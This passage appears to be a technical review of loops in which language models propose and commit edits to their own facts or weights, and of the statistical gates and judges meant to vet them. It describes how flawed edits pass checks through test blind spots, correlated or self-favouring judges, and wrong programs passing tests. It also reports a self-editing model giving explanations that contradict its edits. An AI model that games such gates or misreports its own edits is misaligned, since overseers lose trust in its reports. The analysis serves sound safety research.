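| True gain | Hoeffding, one test | Hoeffding, one of 200 tests | Wins and losses, one test | Wins and losses, one of 200 tests |
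|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7,200 | 13,800 | Impossible with 4% changed | Impossible with 4% changed |
| 1 point | 180,000 | 344,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 0.1 point | 18 million | 34 million | 250,000 | 750,000 |

Dividing the budget among 200 tests doubles or triples the number of questions. Dividing the gain by ten multiplies it by a hundred.

This makes a broad score nearly useless for judging a single correction. If a model holds 100,000 beliefs, as in the earlier example, correcting one of them raises its accuracy by 0.001 percentage points. The Hoeffding test would need about 180 billion pairs to detect that change. A random set of 500 questions has only a 0.5% chance of including the corrected belief.

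The gate should therefore test the corrected fact directly, which takes very few questions. Suppose the incumbent answers "Whitlock" to every wording of the question about Orrin's chief executive, and the candidate names Ferrer on 12 of 20 rewordings. The candidate then has 12 wins and no losses, so p = 1/2¹² ≈ 0.00024, which passes at the 0.025% level, a two-hundredth of a 5% budget. The invented gate requires 18 out of 20, which is more than statistical significance requires, but an operator will want the fact to hold in most wordings anyway. The calculation assumes that the rewordings resemble a random sample of the ways users ask, so twelve near-copies of one sentence would not be enough. It also measures only whether the model now names Ferrer, not whether he is the right answer.

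### Limiting harm to everything else

For the model's other knowledge, the gate needs evidence that the edit did little damage, not that it improved anything. A small test that finds no significant drop doesn't provide that evidence. A noninferiority test instead starts from the assumption that the candidate is worse by at least ε, a margin the operator chooses as the largest loss worth tolerating. The gate commits the edit only if the results make that assumption implausible.

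The invented gate for Orrin allows at most 2 changes among 400 unrelated answers. An edit that changes 2 passes, but at 95% confidence its true rate of change across all unrelated answers could be as high as 1.6%. Even with no changes among the 400, the true rate could be as high as 0.75%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions with no changes. If the gate measures a drop in score instead, the table above applies. Showing that a harmless edit loses less than 1 point takes as many questions as proving a gain of 1 point.

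If a gate tolerates a small loss on each edit, the losses can add up. With a margin of 0.1 points and a gate that always compares the candidate with the latest accepted model, 200 edits could lower the score by up to 20 points even though each edit passed.

Medical statisticians had already met this problem, which they called bio-creep, in drug trials where each new drug only has to be not much worse than the previous one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied it in diagnostic software that updates itself, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients that the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears), and treated an update as acceptable if it was no more than 5 points worse on either. In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one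 measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the two measures taking turns to lose. Under a policy that compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures fell from about 0.79 to 0.72 over an average of about nine approved updates.

Also comparing each candidate with the original model would stop this. The total loss since the start would then have to stay within one margin, however many edits the loop makes. In the same simulation, a policy that compared updates only with the original kept both measures near 0.78.

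But the original shouldn't be the only reference, because a loop could then lose all its later gains. Feng and colleagues also simulated updates that improved for a while and then alternately worsened and recovered. Comparison with the original alone ended at 0.749 on both measures, against 0.799 for their own policy, which requires each update to pass a comparison with every version approved so far. A loop with hundreds of edits could approximate this by comparing each candidate with the current version, the original and a few saved versions in between. It should leave the edited facts out of the comparison with the original, because 200 successful corrections could otherwise offset 200 spoiled answers in the score.

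Feng and colleagues also noticed that spreading an error budget over an unlimited run leaves too little for later tests. Their policy therefore counts errors only within a recent window, so the loop can reuse the budget later. This keeps approvals possible but gives up the lifetime guarantee. They conclude that fast approval with indefinite error control may need a thorough human review every couple of years.

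*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these error guarantees require the data to follow the same distribution throughout. When Feng and colleagues simulated a case where the better of two versions kept changing, their policy averaged 0.69, slightly worse than the 0.71 from never updating.

### Limiting the share of bad edits

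A gate designed to avoid even one false commit may reject nearly every edit when it has few questions. TRUST, which Gao, Qi and Cui published in November 2026, instead limits the expected share of accepted edits that are bad, meaning that they lose at least a margin ε.

Its test works like a series of bets against the assumption that the edit is bad. Let D be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on a question, and let Y = (1 + D)/2, so that a loss counts 0, a tie ½ and a win 1. For a bad edit, the average of Y is at most u = (1 − ε)/2. The test starts with a capital of 1, and after each question it multiplies the capital by

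1 + η(Y − u)/u

where η, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the capital staked on that question. If the edit is bad, these factors average at most 1, so the capital isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Statisticians call the capital an e-value. The gate may look at it after every question and commit as soon as it reaches 1/α, which an ordinary fixed-size test doesn't allow. (Wu and colleagues offer a test of the same kind.)

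With a margin of 10 points and half the capital staked each time, a win multiplies the capital by 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a loss by 0.5. At a level of 1%, an edit passes if the capital reaches 100. Over 40 questions, eight wins, one loss and 31 ties bring it to about 121, so the edit passes. Five wins, one loss and 34 ties bring it to only 34. TRUST averages the results of four different stakes.

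TRUST's budget works differently from the one in Statistical Gödel Machines. If the loop has already accepted R edits and now accepts a bad one, that edit can make up at most 1/(R + 1) of all the edits accepted by the end. A test at level α therefore adds at most α/(R + 1) to the expected share of bad edits, and TRUST deducts that amount from its budget. Each accepted edit reduces how much of the budget later tests at the same level use, so the gate can be less strict after a run of accepted edits. A language model also reviews each proposal and adjusts how much of the budget to use on it. The guarantee holds even if the model judges badly.

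TRUST also requires stronger evidence when it reuses validation questions. In the main experiments, the correction assumes that reuse inflates a candidate's score by at most 2 points. The operator supplies this assumption, and the guarantee depends on it. In the stress test with 20 reused questions, the gap between the validation gain and the test result exceeded 26 points, although that loop reused its questions far more heavily than the main experiments did.

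Gao, Qi and Cui tested the gate on agents that answer questions about text or write programs, with two language models and 30 rounds per run. The loop edited the agents' instructions, memory and workflow but never the models' weights. The table averages results over the six combinations of task and model. An inferior edit is one that failed to raise the score on 300 test questions. PACE is an earlier gate that controls the risk of each edit separately.

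| Gate | Accepted edits that were inferior | Average final gain |
|---|---|---|
| Commit if the score rises | 45.59% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 points |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.8 points |

TRUST removed most of the inferior edits, but its final gain was only about 1 point higher than the simplest gate's, and the simplest gate did better in two of the six combinations. The starting agents had deliberate flaws, such as an instruction to answer with the first title in the text, so large improvements were possible. With subtler starting errors, the simplest gate might do worse, because more of the edits it accepted would have passed by luck.

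Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machines gate together accepted only three edits across all runs. Each round had at most 40 validation questions, and the version with the Hoeffding test required an observed gain of about 32 points in the first round and 47 by the tenth. The comparison shows how the gate behaves with little data, and it would be much less strict with thousands of questions.

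The TRUST guarantee is much weaker than the measured 2.78%. The settings allowed an expected 30% of accepted edits to lose 10 points or more, and did not limit smaller losses. The results also depended on this wide margin. On one task, the gain was 11.6 points with the standard margin of 10 points and 4.9 points with a margin of 5, and no edits were accepted with a margin of zero. With a margin of 15, 58% of the accepted edits were inferior.

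A 10-point loss per edit would be too large for a loop that corrects stored facts, and a smaller margin requires many more questions. If an edit changes no unrelated answers, every question is a tie. With three quarters of the capital staked each time and no correction for reuse, the capital reaches 100 after 58 ties at a margin of 10 points and after about 6,100 at 0.1 points.

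## What loops run end to end have achieved

Several research teams have built loops that run from proposing an edit to deciding whether to keep it. Three of their systems work with facts and change the weights by training. Three newer ones let the model write the weight change itself, but the teams tested self-improvement on mathematics problems. None of these teams has reported a complete run of the Orrin kind, in which a loop finds a false belief, decides what should replace it, commits the edit and measures the damage to everything else.

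### Loops that teach facts

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL, a system of two nested loops, on facts with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. In the inner loop, the model reads a short passage, writes a list of its implications and trains a LoRA module on the passage and the list. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop uses the scores to train the model to write better lists. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five lists, and the researchers tried each list three times. They kept the list with the best average score for each passage and trained the model to write more like those 50. They ran the outer loop twice.

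The table gives the share of 974 questions that the model answered correctly after training on different texts. For the last column, the model trained on 200 passages together.

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| With implications from the same model, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
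| With implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| With implications from SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model learned almost nothing from training on the passage alone. The outer loop added 7.3 points for single passages but only 2.8 when the model learned 200 passages together. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 on single passages was about seven questions, which could easily be chance. SEAL's model still missed more than half of the questions about a passage it had just trained on.

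SEAL has no automated check that determines whether an edit is kept. The scores determine which lists the model learns to imitate, and as Zhang and Li point out, the system discards the adapted weights after each passage. When Zweiger and colleagues kept the updates and trained on eight passages in a row, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell, although the model didn't collapse. The reward covered only the current passage, so nothing trained the model to retain what it had learned from earlier ones. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising drops in accuracy on earlier passages.

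The outer loop is also slow because every score requires training and testing a model. One round took 750 such trials and about six hours on two high-end GPUs. The loop also needs questions with known answers for every passage. The researchers propose letting the model write the questions while it can still see the passage. That would be easy for Orrin, but a model that misread the announcement could put the same mistake into both the training text and the test.

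Given a subject, Atreja's system ALAS plans a list of topics, searches the web, writes questions and answers with citations, and fine-tunes a model on them. A second model then grades the tuned model's answers. For each question the tuned model misses, ALAS trains it to prefer the reference answer over its own. ALAS then tests the model again and plans the next round around its weak topics. A candidate replaces the current model only if its accuracy on held-out questions rises by at least one percentage point and it loses no more than a set amount on protected topics.

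Accuracy rose from about 15% to 90% on 50 questions about recent versions of the Python programming language, and from at most 10% to about 85% on 40 questions about newly discovered security flaws. Gains this large can't be sampling luck, but there are several reasons to doubt that they measure new knowledge:

- The system seems to repeat the questions the model missed after training it on their answers, so the final score may partly measure memorisation. The pseudocode even runs the evaluation on the training questions, although the text describes a separate set.
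- The low starting score is odd if the base model was GPT-4.1, the example in the paper. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and the newest Python version in the test came out in October 2023.
- If the reference answers come from the same web research as the training data, a false web page would corrupt both the edit and its test.

The gate's one-point requirement is also weaker than it looks. One more right answer on a 50-question test raises the score by two points, so the system commits an update whenever the score rises at all. Atreja reports no measurements of forgetting and no scores for retrieval, the obvious alternative to training. When he removed the web search, the system wrote superficial or wrong answers about new features, and training on those answers didn't improve accuracy.

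A loop can also respond to a failed edit by reworking it. *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its edit requests from benchmarks, so it doesn't look for errors or sources. It extends WISE and keeps several side copies of one weight matrix, with a router that selects which copy, if any, handles a question. After each group of edits, the system collects the edits that still fail and calculates an error rate for each copy. If a rate rises above a threshold, it deletes the worst copy and trains a new one on the failed edits.

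After REPAIR made 1,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the model correctly answered 68% of the edited questions and 65% of their rewordings, and 89% of its unrelated answers were unchanged. With WISE, the figures were 45%, 44% and 51%. The two systems had identical scores after a single edit, so REPAIR's advantage appears only in longer runs. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 65.9% to 63.3% after 100 edits.

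REPAIR checks an edit only after writing it, and only for whether the model gives the requested answer, so it would keep reworking a false edit until the model stated it reliably. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the new copy trains only on failed edits, so an operator should make sure that the successful edits in a deleted copy survive. REPAIR also needs a test with free-form answers, because WISE did badly in the realistic test by Yang and colleagues.

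### Editing weights without training

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues described a different kind of proposer in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and asked it to improve the model's mathematics without training. GPT-6 Astra could analyse the weights with Python code and test its edits on practice problems. According to Ling and colleagues, it traced the small model's failures to a single direction in two layers and removed that direction, changing 0.016% of the weights. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

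A direction here is a vector u of length one in the space of a layer's outputs. Removing a share α of it means replacing the weight matrix W with

W − αuuᵀW

Suppose a layer outputs (3, 4) and u is (1, 0). With α = 1 the edited layer outputs (0, 4), and with α = 0.05 it outputs (2.85, 4). The edit shrinks the output's component along u and leaves the rest unchanged.

The gain came mainly from getting the small model to finish its answers. Qwen3.5-0.8B reasons at length before answering and often gets stuck repeating itself. Ling and colleagues found that it failed to finish answering about 90% of questions within a limit of roughly 32,000 tokens. Almost every answer an edit corrected was one the original model had never finished. Across all the models they evaluated, accuracy fell almost linearly as the share of unfinished answers rose.

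An edit can raise a model's score sharply by helping it finish more answers, even if the model gets no better at mathematics. For example, if a hypothetical model finishes 10% of its answers and gets 90% of those right, it scores 9%. If an edit lets it finish 60% at the same accuracy, it scores 54%.

Two other results support this explanation. GPT-6 Astra couldn't improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely repeats itself. And the simpler of its two published edits for Qwen, which sets 256 columns of one matrix to zero, did no better than the best random edits. Ling and colleagues applied 352 random edits to Qwen for each of two sets of problems. The best scored 22.3% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 14.0% on MATH500, compared with 22.0% and 13.8% for GPT-6 Astra's simpler edit. Its stronger edit scored 66.9% and 49.5%, but the random sampler couldn't have produced it,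 because it uses a direction calculated from the model's internal activity.

On GSM8K, 24 of the 352 random edits raised the score beyond ordinary run-to-run variation, 78 lowered it, and the rest had no measurable effect. But a loop only needs to find one of the 24, and a gate with an answer key can identify it.

### A small model that edits itself

In Self-WSP, Ling and colleagues test whether Qwen3.5-0.8B can do the same job on its own weights. The model receives a list of 318 tensors (arrays of weights), chooses one or two, and receives some of their values and summary statistics. It also receives its results on practice problems. It then proposes a simple edit, such as multiplying a block of weights by a number. Software applies the edit to a copy of the model and tests the copy on two batches of practice problems. The edit stays if the copy solves enough extra problems in total without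 doing worse on either batch. The edited model then writes the next proposal.

The loop had two versions. The first listed the tensors in random order, tested edits on batches of 32 problems, and kept any edit that produced at least one more correct answer. The second listed them layer by layer, used batches of 128, and required at least three more correct answers.

The second version produced the best result, raising GSM8K accuracy from 11.8% to 61.0%. That model was the best of 24 runs, chosen by its score on separate validation questions. To see what an ordinary run achieves, the researchers picked six runs per problem set in advance and tested them regardless of how they performed. Those runs gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 points on MATH500. On the validation questions, 11 of the 24 GSM8K runs gained more than 23 points, and the other 13 gained less than 10.

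The model's proposals show little sign of understanding. Of 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or broke an explicit instruction. The first layer received 62% of the valid edits when the list was in layer order, but only 2.9% when the order was random. The model mostly edited whatever came first, and the first layer happened to contain a tensor that controls how quickly the effect of earlier text fades in that layer. Every model the researchers selected from the second version had an edit to that tensor.

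Just before making the edit behind the 61.0% result, the model had read that one tensor had a mean of −1.979. It multiplied a neighbouring tensor by that number and added the same number to the first. It explained that someone had wrongly multiplied the weights by −1.9795 and that the edit would undo the mistake. Undoing it would require division, so the explanation contradicts the edit. Even so, correct answers on the two practice batches rose from 12 to 78 and from 20 to 87. The model explained another kept edit with "The cost of one chair is $11", which it had copied from an answer to a practice problem. A ledger that stores such explanations as evidence would mislead whoever reviews it.

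The first version's gate was too weak. More than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on the validation questions. Larger batches reduced that share, but on competition problems a third of the rounds that kept an edit still lowered accuracy.

Ling and colleagues also replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits under the first version's rules. On GSM8K, the best random search reached 32.8% and the best self-editing run 31.9%. On MATH500, self-editing reached 17.3%, while random search found no improvement with the same number of attempts and reached 13.6% with about 70% more. The model's proposals were somewhat better than chance on the harder problems. The researchers didn't run random search under the second version, so there is no random result to compare with the 61.0%. A random program that favoured the first layer might have done just as well.

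There was little evidence that the loop made the model a better editor. A control in which the original model wrote all the proposals and only the problem-solving copy changed worked about as well on average. Some of the best models improved further when the researchers continued their runs, reaching 62.2% on GSM8K and 32.2% on MATH500. But most of the extra gain came soon after these runs switched to the second version of the loop and found the same first-layer edit. Of three ordinary MATH500 runs continued for another eight rounds, one gained three points, one ended where it began, and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4%.

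### Larger models and hidden tests

Zhang and Li's system, SELFWRITE, uses a larger model, better tools and a stricter automated check. In each generation, Qwen3.8-27B answers 500 new problems four times each. It can read its answers, compare its internal activity on right and wrong ones, and write a program that builds a low-rank change to its weights. Eight separate sessions produce one candidate change each. Software limits the size of every change and tests each one on 500 hidden problems, again with four answers per problem. The software then merges the change with the largest gain, if that gain is above zero. In later sessions, the model sees the scores but never the hidden problems.

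Over five generations, accuracy on the hidden gate problems rose 2.50 points, from 73.95% to 76.45%. The first four generations added 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points, and the fifth added nothing. The 0.10-point gain is a difference of two answers out of 2,000. On 500 other problems that the loop never used, accuracy rose 1.45 points, from 76.30% to 77.75%. The gain on unused problems is normally somewhat smaller when a loop reuses its gate problems to pick the best of eight candidates.

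Zhang and Li report no confidence intervals for these gains, although their software calculates one for each candidate. The original model's results allow a rough estimate. It got 76.30% of its answers right and solved 82.60% of the problems at least once in four attempts. Those figures fit a model that always solves 66% of the problems, never solves 13%, and has success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the remaining 21%. The difference between two runs of such a model on 500 problems would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. The gain of 1.45 points is therefore small but probably real, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 2.6 points. The real interval is probably wider, since an edit may help some problems and harm others.

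SELFWRITE's results include no comparison with random edits and no run in which the original model did all the editing, so it's hard to tell how much the model's analysis contributed or whether merging the edits made it a better editor. Zhang and Li also don't report how many answers ran out of tokens before and after the edits, so the gain could come from finishing more answers, as it did in the smaller model.

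Fan and colleagues report this for their method, self-rewriting, and it explains much of their gain. They gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights, a Python session that blocked all training, and a limited number of runs of itself. In one session, 80.5% of the model's answers hit the 4,096-token limit, but 96% of the answers it finished were right. The model correctly concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it was failing to stop.

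In the main experiment, software tested each proposed edit once on reserved practice problems, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw it. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions. The researchers tested the submitted edits on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers per problem. The edit from the eighth session raised accuracy by 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%, and the edit from the second raised it by 4.0 points. Both gains are far too large to be chance. The better edit added 0.5 to one setting in every linear-attention layer, a type of layer that keeps a running summary of earlier text. After this change, fewer answers ran out of tokens.

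The three submitted edits don't build on one another, because each session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. Fan and colleagues report that the accuracy of the model in use only rose over the eight sessions. But since each session compared its edit with the original model, the procedure could have replaced a good edit with a weaker one that still beat the original. A loop meant to accumulate improvements should compare each candidate with the model in use.

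Results from an earlier protocol without the reserved test show why that check is useful. The 27B model removed 5% of a direction from one layer and measured a gain of 7.3 points on 39 practice problems, but the gain on the 490 unseen problems was only 1.1 points. Part of the difference may come from the token limit, which was four times higher in the second test. A 9B model in the same family tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so it could not detect a loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on unseen problems from 47.5% to zero. An external gate with a few ordinary problems would have blocked that edit.

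Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-edit emerges with scale, because the 2B, 4B and 9B models all failed. They may be right, but the comparison uses only one or two sessions per model size.

In their most impressive demonstration, the 27B model repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy with noise, which reduced its accuracy on mathematics problems to zero. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median and found a ratio of 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in every other. The model capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, against 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%. The other 19 changes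 were unnecessary and apparently harmful, but they passed the model's tests because the copy with all 20 changes was still so much better than the broken one. A gate could catch such changes by testing the parts of an edit separately.

### What the mathematics results mean for facts

The table includes the weight-space programming experiment because the last three loops build on it. Some of its controls come from the later work by Ling and colleagues.

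| Loop | Proposer | Edit | Gate | Main result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA training on text it wrote | None; scores select which text to imitate | 32.7% to 47.0% on questions about single passages | 46.3% with text from GPT-4.1 |
| ALAS | An agent with web search | Fine-tuning on questions and answers it wrote | One-point gain, with limited losses on protected topics | About 15% to 90% on 50 Python questions | No scores for retrieval |
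| REPAIR | A training algorithm, given the facts | Side copies of one matrix | None before writing; a high error rate triggers retraining | 68% of edited questions right after 1,000 edits | 45% with WISE |
| Weight-space programming | GPT-6 Astra | Removes a direction from two layers of a 0.8B model | Tests on practice problems | 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH500 | Random edits match its simpler edit, not this one |
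| Self-WSP | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Rescales or shifts small blocks of weights | Gain on two practice batches | 11.8% to 61.0% on GSM8K, best of 24 runs; average gain of 24.7 points in six runs picked in advance | Random search matches the weaker version on GSM8K, not on MATH500 |
| SELFWRITE | Qwen3.8-27B | A program that builds a low-rank change | Best of eight, if it gains on 500 hidden problems | 76.30% to 77.75% on unseen problems | The unedited model |
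| Self-rewriting | Qwen3.5-27B | Code that alters its weights | A reserved test, then the model decides | 57.2% to 63.8% on unseen problems, best of eight sessions | The unedited model, with the same random seeds |

The mathematics experiments show that a language model can write a change to its own weights that improves its answers to questions it has never seen, and that software can select such changes without a person approving each one. Much of the rest of the setup, including hidden test problems, paired comparisons and edits stored as short programs, would work for any subject.

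The fault they corrected, however, was endless repetition, which is very different from a wrong fact. Repetition spoils thousands of answers at once, so fixing it can raise a broad test score by tens of points. Many unrelated changes can also fix it. Setting columns to zero, removing a direction and adjusting how quickly a layer forgets all helped the same small model, so a search with many attempts has a fair chance of finding one that works. Correcting a fact, such as changing "Whitlock" to "Ferrer", affects a handful of questions and has one right answer, which a random change to the weights has practically no chance of producing.

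The repair experiment doesn't carry over easily either. The noise pushed weights far outside the normal range, where a simple statistic could detect them. But a model learns through ordinary training that Whitlock runs Orrin, and there is no reason to expect the weights behind that belief to look unusual now that she has retired.

An edit that makes a model stop sooner also differs from a factual edit in what counts as success. It is supposed to affect answers everywhere, and the tests above count that as success, whereas a factual edit should change a few answers and leave the rest alone. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that self-editing may introduce behaviour that a mathematics benchmark doesn't measure. A gain of 6.6 points on mathematics problems doesn't show whether the model still gives the right location for Orrin's headquarters.

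A model may still be able to write a factual edit. SELFWRITE's toolkit already includes an operation that makes a chosen input vector k produce an extra output in a chosen direction, which is essentially what ROME does when it writes a new fact. To test this directly, researchers could give the model that toolkit and a few hundred edit requests with their sources. They could then compare its edits with those from ROME, LoRA training and random search, allowing each method the same number of attempts and checking every edit against rewordings and unrelated facts. They should also pick some runs in advance and report them whatever the outcome, as Ling and colleagues did, because the best of 24 runs is a poor guide to what an operator would get from a single run.

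## How edits come to pass the checks without being right

A gate can accept wrong edits even when its statistics are sound. An error budget limits how often an edit passes by luck, but the test may not measure what the operator cares about. If all the questions miss the same kind of error, an edit with that error passes on fresh questions as easily as on old ones. Such an edit can get through because a search happened to find the gap in the questions, because the judge makes the same mistake as the proposer, or because someone trained the proposer on the gate's verdicts.

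### Search finds a blind spot

Suppose an edit makes the model produce "Luis Ferrer" whenever a sentence mentions Orrin Marine and its chief executive, regardless of the other words. The model then answers every rewording of the question correctly, but it also completes "The chief executive of Orrin Marine is not" with "Luis Ferrer".

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods for this fault, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. One edit changed the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with anything else. The researchers also tried the reverse, editing in the statement that her mother language is not English and then asking what it is. The table shows how often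 a Llama 3 model gave the edit's target ("English" in this example) after 2,000 MEMIT edits from each of four test sets.

| Test set | Plain edit, plain question | Plain edit, negated question | Negated edit, plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

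The first column should be near 100% and the other two near zero. On three of the sets, the model usually gave the target whether or not the question contained "not". Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse under negation, but that is too strong for Wiki-CounterFact, where the Llama model gave the target after "not" only 4% to 8% of the time. Language models also handle negation badly in general, so a loop that adopts this test should first run it on the incumbent, using facts the incumbent already holds.

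Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer for 93.4% of the MEMIT edits from Multi-CounterFact, but got only 37.3% right when asked to judge the same facts as true-or-false statements. Those edits were deliberately false, so the model may have been drawing on what it had learned before the edits, and true corrections might do better.

*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) describes how an edited model may give the new answer and then return to the old one later in the same reply. A test based on the new answer's probability can't detect this. The paper therefore counts an edit as successful only if the reply, cut off at 50 tokens, contains the new answer and omits the old one. For Orrin, that rule would wrongly fail the reply "Luis Ferrer, who succeeded Dana Whitlock".

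A loop that tries many edits and keeps whatever passes is more likely to find a gap in the checks than the editors in these experiments, which weren't searching for gaps. If one in fifty wrong edits happens to pass the tests, a hundred wrong attempts have an 87% chance of including at least one that passes. The small model in Self-WSP made thousands of proposals.

The clearest measurement of this effect comes from software. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks with automated tests. A single attempt produced a wrong program that passed the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks, and repeated attempts raised that to 28.5%. The papers on the fact-editing loops described earlier report no comparable figure.

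The sign of a blind spot is a wide gap between scores on the usual forms of question and scores on a form the loop has never used. The defence is to rotate the forms, for example between plain questions, instructions, negations, true-or-false statements and questions about the past. Suppose the operator has ten forms, a wrong edit fails on three of them, and the gate draws four at random. The draw misses all three with probability

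(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (10 × 9 × 8 × 7) = 1/6

A wrong edit with a one-in-six chance of passing one draw of test forms has a 1/216 chance of passing three separate draws, so the loop should draw new forms each time it retests a committed edit. It should also limit how often it resubmits a failed edit, since each resubmission gives the edit another one-in-six chance of passing. Drawing new forms takes staff time, because someone has to write them and check that each has a clear right answer. It also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare unless both models answer the same draw.

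### Judges that make the same mistakes

A second judge adds little if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If each judge passes 10% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only 1% of wrong answers get past both. But if the second judge repeats 80% of the first one's mistakes, 8% get past both.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models shared mistakes on 14,042 multiple-choice questions about academic and professional subjects. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Using one model's answers as the answer key for the rest overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the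 same company as that model, because it marked shared mistakes as right. This is the closest of the studies to factual editing because its questions test knowledge, but none of its models had been edited.

Two studies from 2026 measured panels of judges. Both estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The panel is equivalent to k independent judges when r is 0, and to one when r is 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven families, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

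In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several panels at picking the better response in each of the same 400 pairs. The last three rows of the table come from that study.

| Panel | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority vote | Accuracy of single judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% (the best) |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 3.8 | 60.3% | 63% (average) |
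| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 92% (average) |
| Six frontier models and five small ones | 3.8 | 91.5% | 78% (average) |

In Kohli's main test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

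The three frontier judges in the third row come from different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two judges have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong with probability p² + rp(1 − p), so the second is also wrong on a share p + r(1 − p) of the first one's mistakes. With p = 0.08 and r = 0.56, that share is about 60%. If two judges with that correlation each passed 10% of wrong answers, about 6% of wrong answers would pass both.

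Pairing a strong judge with a weak one reduces the overlap in their errors, but the weak judge may block many good edits. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open ones. Because the small judges were wrong on about 34% of the pairs, a frontier judge and a small one would still both be wrong on about 3.6%, against 4.8% for two frontier judges. If the gate requires both to approve and the small judge errs equally in both directions, the small judge alone would block about a third of the good edits.

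A different type of model may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, another kind of automated judge. Better vote counting doesn't solve the problem. The methods Kohli tried recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Neither of the special rules Hossain and colleagues tested beat a plain majority vote on eight fact-checking datasets.

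### Judges that favour their own answers

When the proposer is also the judge, it may rate its own output too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested models on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found the same bias in models that handle both images and text, and signs that models in the Qwen family are also biased towards one another's output. A model from the same family as the proposer may therefore not be a neutral judge.

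Some of the reported bias of models toward their own answers may be due to chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a model tends to answer hard questions wrongly and that its judgments on those questions are also uncertain, so it may pick its own wrong answer at random. To separate the two effects, the paper replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, and counts only the extra preference for the judge's own answer as self-preference. A self-correction loop could run the same control on its own judge.

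For the Orrin edit, this bias should matter little when the judge only compares a name with "Luis Ferrer". It matters more when the judge assesses the proposer's argument for trusting a source, or checks whether thirty training sentences describe the appointment accurately.

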